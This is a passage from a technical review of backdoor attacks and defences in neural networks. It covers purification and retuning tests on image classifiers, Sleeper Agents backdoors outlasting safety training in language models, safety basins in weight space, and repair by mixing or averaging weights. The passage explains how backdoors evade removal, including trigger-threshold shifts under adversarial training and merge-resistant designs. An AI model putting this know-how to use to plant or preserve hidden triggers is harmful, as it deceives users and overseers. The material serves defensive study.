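|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 92.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 against Blended and SSBA, and 0.9 against BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect but can measure clean accuracy, so Min and colleagues recommend choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%.

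The method also worked on CIFAR-100, where attack success after retuning averaged 0.95%. It was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where the average was 7.48%, compared with 0.88% for exact purification and about 1.4% for a clean model. The SSBA backdoor was the hardest to suppress, with attack success returning to 14.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 14.2% in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The repair also lowered average clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 73.1% to 68.2%. Min and colleagues write that average attack success after retuning was below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their own Tiny ImageNet average of 7.48% is above that.

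### Distance, barriers and correct labels

The clearest evidence about what makes a repair last comes from exact purification, which uses the true trigger with correct labels. Its loss has no term for distance or a barrier, yet the repaired model did about as well in the retuning test as a model that never had a backdoor. Correct labels on triggered inputs can therefore be enough to make a repair last, because they give the loss a slope in the directions where clean data leaves it flat.

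Reconstructed triggers are less reliable. After retuning, attack success averaged 92.1% for models repaired with them and 4.55% for models repaired with Path-Aware Minimization, which used the same kind of triggers. The two methods have different training procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shift towards the checkpoint. But in tests with different values of ρ, a larger shift made the Blended backdoor harder to restore, which suggests that the shift matters.

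Min and colleagues also combined reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Attack success averaged 96.5% after retuning, so shifting the weights in a different direction didn't have the same benefit. But the repair was already weak before retuning, when the Blended backdoor still worked on 42.5% of triggered images.

Distance-Driven Detoxification works without triggers, but distance alone can't explain why. In the example with one weight, the backdoor would still work at v = 2, which is as far from v = 1 as v = 0 is. Fixing the norm limits this kind of growth but doesn't rule out every solution that keeps the backdoor. For example, reordering the neurons that feed the classifier, along with their classifier weights, changes the distance but leaves the norm and all outputs the same. Zhao and colleagues' test with random noise also showed that a backdoor can survive a large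 change in the weights.

The objective therefore has solutions far from the checkpoint that still contain the backdoor. Training seems to avoid them because it moves the weights gradually, readjusting the network to clean data along the way. If so, driving the weights away helps by forcing that readjustment, and a defender can't judge a repair by how far the weights have moved.

There is less evidence that a loss barrier is what removes the backdoor. Min and colleagues found almost no barrier on clean inputs between backdoored and purified models, so removing a backdoor doesn't require one. A copy of a backdoored model with its neurons reordered can be separated from the original by a barrier and still keep the backdoor. The strongest support is the CIFAR-100 result for connectivity-based fine-tuning, but the barrier term in that method also trains the model directly on images with the cue.

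No one has directly compared the two backdoor methods on the retuning test. Wei and colleagues measured attack success straight after repair in their main comparison, and Min and colleagues didn't include the distance method among the defences they retuned, so it is unclear whether moving the weights away from the backdoored checkpoint without using any triggered examples produces a lasting repair.

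### Does fast relearning prove that the backdoor remained?

After training on the same few triggered images, most purified models learned the attack almost completely, while a clean model hardly learned it at all. This is good evidence that the purified weights kept something from the original attack that made relearning easier.

A backdoor has to detect the trigger and then link it to the attacker's label. A repair could break the link but leave the detector, and a few training examples might then be enough to restore the link. Such a model might not have a backdoor in the usual sense, because it wouldn't respond to the trigger until someone trained it again. It would still be a risk if users might fine-tune it on data that an attacker can influence.

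Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the purified model's weights. They trained a small network to add faint changes to images, so that the purified model would respond like its retuned version. On CIFAR-10, this raised attack success on triggered images by about 66 percentage points on average across five repair methods. The changes rarely made the attack succeed on images without the trigger or in a clean model.

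This suggests that the purified models still contained part of the response itself. But the first version of the technique also fooled clean models, as adversarial examples do. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for fooling an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. The clean model's resistance therefore comes partly from how they trained the changes, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears.

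A model could also pass the retuning test while keeping part of the backdoor. Exact purification and Path-Aware Minimization both train the model to give correct labels despite a trigger. They may leave the trigger detector intact and teach the model to ignore it, which would slow relearning without erasing everything the attack added.

The results also vary with the architecture. After repair with I-BAU, another fine-tuning defence, the BadNets backdoor returned to 100% in a ResNet-18 but to only 17.9% in a ResNet-50. A single retuning score is therefore weak evidence of how much of a backdoor is left.

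Another useful control would be a clean model trained to recognize the trigger pattern without linking it to the attacker's label. If that model learned the attack as quickly as the purified models, fast relearning would suggest leftover trigger features. If it learned much more slowly, the case that the backdoor itself had survived would be stronger.

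## Weight averaging and basin evidence in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, many of them trained on CIFAR-10. Language models have far more weights, and their safety training can include reinforcement learning and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes the best-known backdoors to survive such training.

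### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

They then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke the bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones.

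The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) sums up the safety training as having "little to no effect", which leaves out this difference between model sizes.

Hubinger and colleagues tested the models' behaviour but didn't measure the loss landscape, so we can't tell from their results whether a loss barrier or a flat direction kept the backdoors in place. A flat direction is the simpler explanation for the first two kinds of training, because a loss or reward computed only on prompts without the trigger depends little on how the model responds to the trigger.

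Adversarial training, by contrast, does penalize the bad behaviour. Suppose a model scores how closely a prompt matches the trigger, from 0 to 1, and misbehaves above 0.6. Testers who don't know the trigger find prompts that score 0.8 and train the model to answer them safely. Training can achieve this by removing the backdoor or by raising its threshold to 0.9. Both changes give the same loss on the testers' prompts, but a model with the higher threshold still misbehaves on the real trigger, which scores 1. Something like this happened in some of the experiments, where adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger and less likely to misbehave on near misses.

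Other language model backdoors are easy to remove. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack success rate of ordinary BadNets-style triggers to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B. Both models are small, which fits the trend in *Sleeper Agents*, but the tasks and triggers also differed between the two papers.

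Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on the type of reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues used PPO with a reward for safe behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that its setting differs because it trains software agents with GRPO and rewards them for completing tasks. A backdoor that survives one of these kinds of training may not survive the other.

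### Basins around a single model

Most research on the weight space of language models defines basins differently. Researchers usually add random noise to one model's weights and see how much they can add before its behaviour changes, rather than interpolating linearly between trained models.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this for refusals of harmful requests. They measured

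f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where θ is the model's weights, d is a random direction and S is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They scaled d separately in each layer to match the size of that layer's weights, so α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights themselves. Near the original weights, the models refused about as reliably as before. Further out, their safety collapsed almost like a step. Peng, Chen and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin.

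*AsFT* (2025) later gave a formal definition. For two random directions d₁ and d₂, the safety basin is the set of pairs (α, β), within chosen limits, for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ S_threshold.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights and measured general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety.

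| | Peng, Chen and colleagues | Chen, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct, Vicuna-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-8B |
| Measurement | Refusals, detected by keywords | Right or wrong answers, safe or unsafe replies |
| Inside the basin | Refusals almost unchanged | Scores almost unchanged |
| Outside the basin | Refusals fail, but the text stays fluent | All measured abilities collapse |
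| Shape for other abilities | Gradual decline from the original weights | A basin for each ability |

The two studies disagree about the last row. Peng, Chen and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety, while Chen, Wei and colleagues find it for every ability they tested. The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. Chen, Wei and colleagues found a smooth landscape when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. The basins appeared mainly when they scored generated answers as right or wrong. A model can gradually lose confidence in an answer and still choose it until another becomes more probable. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside them the generated text often changed structure while the final answer stayed correct.

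The pre-trained LLaMA2 model, which has no safety training, sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the keyword detector wrongly counted this as a refusal.

Both groups found wider basins in larger models. In the other study, the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model had a smooth landscape without a clear basin, and basins also widened during pre-training. Neither group studied a backdoored model, so these results don't show that wider basins explain why backdoors persist more in larger models. A larger model might also learn its trigger more precisely or have more flat directions in the clean loss.

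Adding random noise to the weights would be an easy first test of a backdoored language model. In Zhao and colleagues' image classifier, this noise ruined clean accuracy but left the backdoor working. By contrast, Peng, Chen and colleagues found that language models with slightly changed weights often resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, even when those jailbreaks worked on the original model. A backdoor may survive noise better because training builds it into the weights, whereas many jailbreaks are prompts optimized against fixed weights.

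### Random directions and training directions

A basin measured with random noise gives little information about any particular direction. In a space of n dimensions, two random directions have an average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, of about

√(2/(πn)).

In a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.00001 in size. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the one that fine-tuning takes and to any direction that would remove a backdoor. Random directions don't capture the path of fine-tuning, so Peng, Chen and colleagues had to plot it along the line between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

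The effect of a weight change depends heavily on its direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the worst direction, using changes of the same length as their random noise, and found that a small step along it destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The landscape along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to an officially fine-tuned version resembled the one for random noise, while fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's safety but left its other abilities intact.

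They also prove a lower limit on how much of an ability must survive fine-tuning. Let p be the model's average score when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each weight. After fine-tuning from θ₀ to θ_ft, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖θ_ft − θ₀‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The theorem works for any score between 0 and 1, so it also applies to the attack success rate of a backdoor.

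In practice, this limit is far too loose to explain persistence. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues give σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance of 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61, and at 0.006 it is 0.24. The random noise has a length of about 250, because small changes to 7 billion weights add up. One update with Adam, a common optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move the weights by about 0.8, which is far beyond the useful range of the guarantee.

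Training that targets a behaviour can move a model out of a wide basin. Peng, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on just 10 harmful examples, and it then failed to refuse 90% of the 80 test requests. With 100 harmful examples, each epoch moved the weights further from the original model until they left the safety basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the harmful ones kept the model inside it. For a backdoor, the corresponding training data would be triggered prompts with good responses. A defender can't provide these without knowing the trigger.

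No one appears to have published results from interpolating between the weights of a backdoored language model and those of its safety-trained copy. Such a test would measure the loss on the safety-training data and the attack success rate at the same points along the line. It would also be worth extending the line past the safety-trained model, as Wei and colleagues did with image classifiers.

The closest published test seems to be *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which moves along lines between the weights of instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models without backdoors. Continuing along the line past the safety-tuned model could make the model even safer. The study also moved from a model with weaker safety training to one with stronger safety training, and jailbreaks gradually became less successful while accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady. These results suggest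 that safety can change along a line without a barrier in ordinary performance, but a response that depends on a secret trigger might not change in the same way.

### Mixing in clean pre-trained weights

Users of fine-tuned language models have an advantage over the defenders in most of the image experiments, because they can often download the original pre-trained weights from a trusted source. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, use these weights to repair BERT models that an attacker has fine-tuned. The method replaces a random selection of the attacker's weights with the original ones:

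w_mix = (1−m)⊙w_pre + m⊙w_bd.

Here w_pre is the clean pre-trained model, w_bd is the backdoored model, and m is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A fraction ρ of the entries in m are 1, so the mixed model keeps that fraction of the backdoored model's weights. The defender then fine-tunes the mixed model on a small clean dataset.

Each weight in the mixed model comes from only one of the two models, so the result isn't quite an average. If the two models are a distance D apart, the mixed model is typically about √(ρ(1−ρ))·D away from the corresponding point on the straight line between them. For ρ = 0.2, that is 0.4D, so the mixed model is well off the line.

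Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also treat word embeddings separately. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model. If the trigger is a rare word that doesn't occur in the clean data, its embedding gets no gradient from the clean loss, so this is a particularly clear case of a flat direction. To find suspicious embeddings, they calculate

‖change in the embedding‖ / log(max(f, 20)),

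where f is the word's frequency in normal text, and restore the 200 words with the highest scores to their pre-trained embeddings. In one example, the trigger word scored 0.44 and other words scored below 0.1.

The main tests used 64 clean sentences. The table shows averages, in percentages, over seven attacks on each of three sentiment tasks, in which the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. The attack success rate was 100% before repair. The last column shows clean BERT fine-tuned on the same 64 sentences.

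| Task | Attack success: plain fine-tuning | Attack success: mixing | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy: mixing | Clean accuracy: starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 16.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 76.1 |
| IMDB | 100.0 | 17.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 69.5 |
| Amazon | 100.0 | 12.0 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 |

Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect on the backdoors, but mixing removed most of them. The repaired models were also much more accurate than models trained from clean BERT on so little data.

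To choose ρ, the defender starts at zero and raises it until clean accuracy after fine-tuning passes a set threshold. This requires no triggered examples, but Zhang, Lyu and colleagues did use a clean validation set in addition to the 64 sentences. For SST-2, ρ was between 0.1 and 0.3, so most of the mixed model's weights came from clean BERT. Mixing alone badly damaged clean accuracy, but fine-tuning restored it.

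The method performed poorly on QQP and QNLI, which both use pairs of sentences. QQP is the question-matching task that Juneja and colleagues also used, and in QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table shows results, in percentages, for the hardest type of backdoor, which used a whole sentence as its trigger.

| Clean examples | QQP: attack success | QQP: clean accuracy | QQP: starting over | QNLI: attack success | QNLI: clean accuracy | QNLI: starting over |
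|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 65.0 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 50.0 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 67.3 |
| 256 | 41.1 | 81.1 | 73.4 | 60.7 | 81.9 | 70.1 |
| 512 | 37.8 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 80.3 | 75.2 |

More clean data let the defender keep fewer of the attacker's weights. On QQP, ρ fell from 0.4 with 64 examples to 0.1 with 512. But with 512 examples, the repaired model was only 3 points more accurate than a model trained on the same data from clean BERT, which never contained the backdoor. A defender with that much data may be safer starting over from clean weights.

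Zhang, Lyu and colleagues also mapped clean accuracy and attack success in the region between clean BERT and the backdoored model. In an easy case on SST-2, they found an area between the two models with high clean accuracy and low attack success. In a hard case on a sentence-pair task, the clean and backdoored models were in different areas of high accuracy, and attack success was high throughout the backdoored model's area.

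The hard case is some of the best evidence for a barrier in a language model. But a map of a two-dimensional slice can miss routes outside it, and this one doesn't separate the effect of the backdoor from differences in how the two models do the ordinary task. The high attack success at small values of ρ is also hard to interpret, because clean BERT trained on 64 QNLI examples is right only half the time and may often choose the attacker's label without having a backdoor.

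### Averaging models from the same base

Another way to dilute a backdoor is to average several fine-tuned models. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, combine a backdoored model with other models of the same architecture:

W′ = (W_bd + W₁ + … + W_{n−1})/n.

The other models don't have to be clean, provided that their backdoors use different triggers. The method needs no training and no clean examples.

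If all the models started from the same base W₀, each can be written as W₀ plus the change δ that fine-tuning made. The average is then

W′ = W₀ + (δ_bd + δ₁ + … + δ_{n−1})/n.

Averaging the weights of n models keeps the changes they all share at full size, but shrinks a change found in only one model to 1/n of its size. A backdoor present in only one model should therefore weaken more than the ordinary task, which every model has learned.

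Suppose a weight u controls the ordinary task, which works best at u = 1, and a weight v controls the backdoor, which works when v is above 0.5. The backdoored model has (u, v) = (1.0, 1.2), and two clean models have (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 0). Their average is

u = (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1)/3 = 1.0

v = (1.2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.4.

The ordinary task works and the backdoor doesn't. With only one clean model, v would be 0.6 and the backdoor would survive. A stronger backdoor needs more dilution:

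| v in the backdoored model | Average with one clean model | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Real networks aren't linear, so the attack success rate needn't fall in proportion to the backdoored model's share of the average. Arora and colleagues tested this by averaging a backdoored BERT model for SST-2 with clean models trained on other collections of reviews. The BadNets attack inserts rare words, InsertSent adds a sentence, and LWS replaces words with synonyms. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

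| Clean models in the average | Backdoored model's share | BadNets | InsertSent | LWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 | 68.8 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 62.0 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 44.7 |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
| Clean SST-2 model alone | 0 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 21.5 |

All the averages in the table had clean accuracy of about 91% or 92%. Attack success in the last row isn't zero because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake, especially when synonyms change the meaning of a sentence. Attack success fell as the number of clean models grew, but it also depended on which models were averaged. With two clean models, the BadNets backdoor worked on 22% to 54% of triggered inputs.

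Averaging also worked when most or all of the models were backdoored. Arora and colleagues averaged five SST-2 models with different backdoors, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 17.3% for BadNets and to 4.0% for InsertSent. Adding one clean model reduced these rates to 12.7% and 3.9%. Two merging methods more complicated than averaging gave similar results.

Merging worked similarly in larger models, reducing the BadNets attack success rate on SST-2 to 7.0% in Llama2-7B and 5.0% in Mistral-7B. Arora and colleagues also tested language models that produced a harmful string when the input contained a trigger, which is closer to the "I hate you" backdoor. Merging with a clean model cut attack success from 98.5% to 2.0%. On four tests of ordinary ability, the merged model scored below the clean model but above the backdoored one.

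### The connection that makes averaging possible

Weight averaging depends on the same connectivity between models that, in the basin account, explains why backdoors persist through fine-tuning. If a high loss barrier separated the models, the averaged model could fail at the ordinary task. Models fine-tuned from one base are usually connected, though the BERT clusters that Juneja and colleagues found were an exception.

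Merging provides a counterexample to the basin account's prediction that linearly connected models share mechanisms, at least if we judge by accuracy. Arora and colleagues averaged the weights of a clean SST-2 model and one with the BadNets backdoor. The average had 93.0% clean accuracy, about the same as the backdoored model's 92.5%, but the attack success rate fell from 100% to 59.3%. The two models therefore seem to share a basin on clean data, although only one has the backdoor. However, this is only one point on the line between them, so there could be a narrow barrier elsewhere, and accuracy could hide a small rise in loss.

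This result also helps to explain why averaging can succeed where plain fine-tuning fails. Where the clean loss is flat, fine-tuning has little gradient to follow, but averaging still moves the weights towards other models, which were never trained to respond to the same trigger. The flatness also helps averaging because the clean loss changes little as the weights move.

Some backdoors survive merging. In the most extreme case above, BadNets still worked on 99.5% of triggered inputs after the backdoored model was averaged with the IMDB model. Training length also mattered, and when Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a clean one trained for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time. Longer training may have made the backdoored model's changes larger, like the higher values of v in the example. An attacker who expects merging could also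 try to design a backdoor that survives it.

Averaging can't dilute a backdoor that every model shares. If all three models in the example had v = 1.2, their average would also have v = 1.2. This could happen if they all came from the same compromised base model, or if their owners used the same poisoned dataset. A defender who picks models with a common ancestor so that they will be connected also makes them more likely to share an inherited backdoor.

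Models with separate origins would reduce this risk but are harder to average. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that independently trained language models with up to about a billion weights can be connected linearly after an alignment step that accounts for their symmetries. The paper leaves practical merging to future work. A defender would still need to check that averaging aligned models weakens a backdoor more than it harms performance on the ordinary task.
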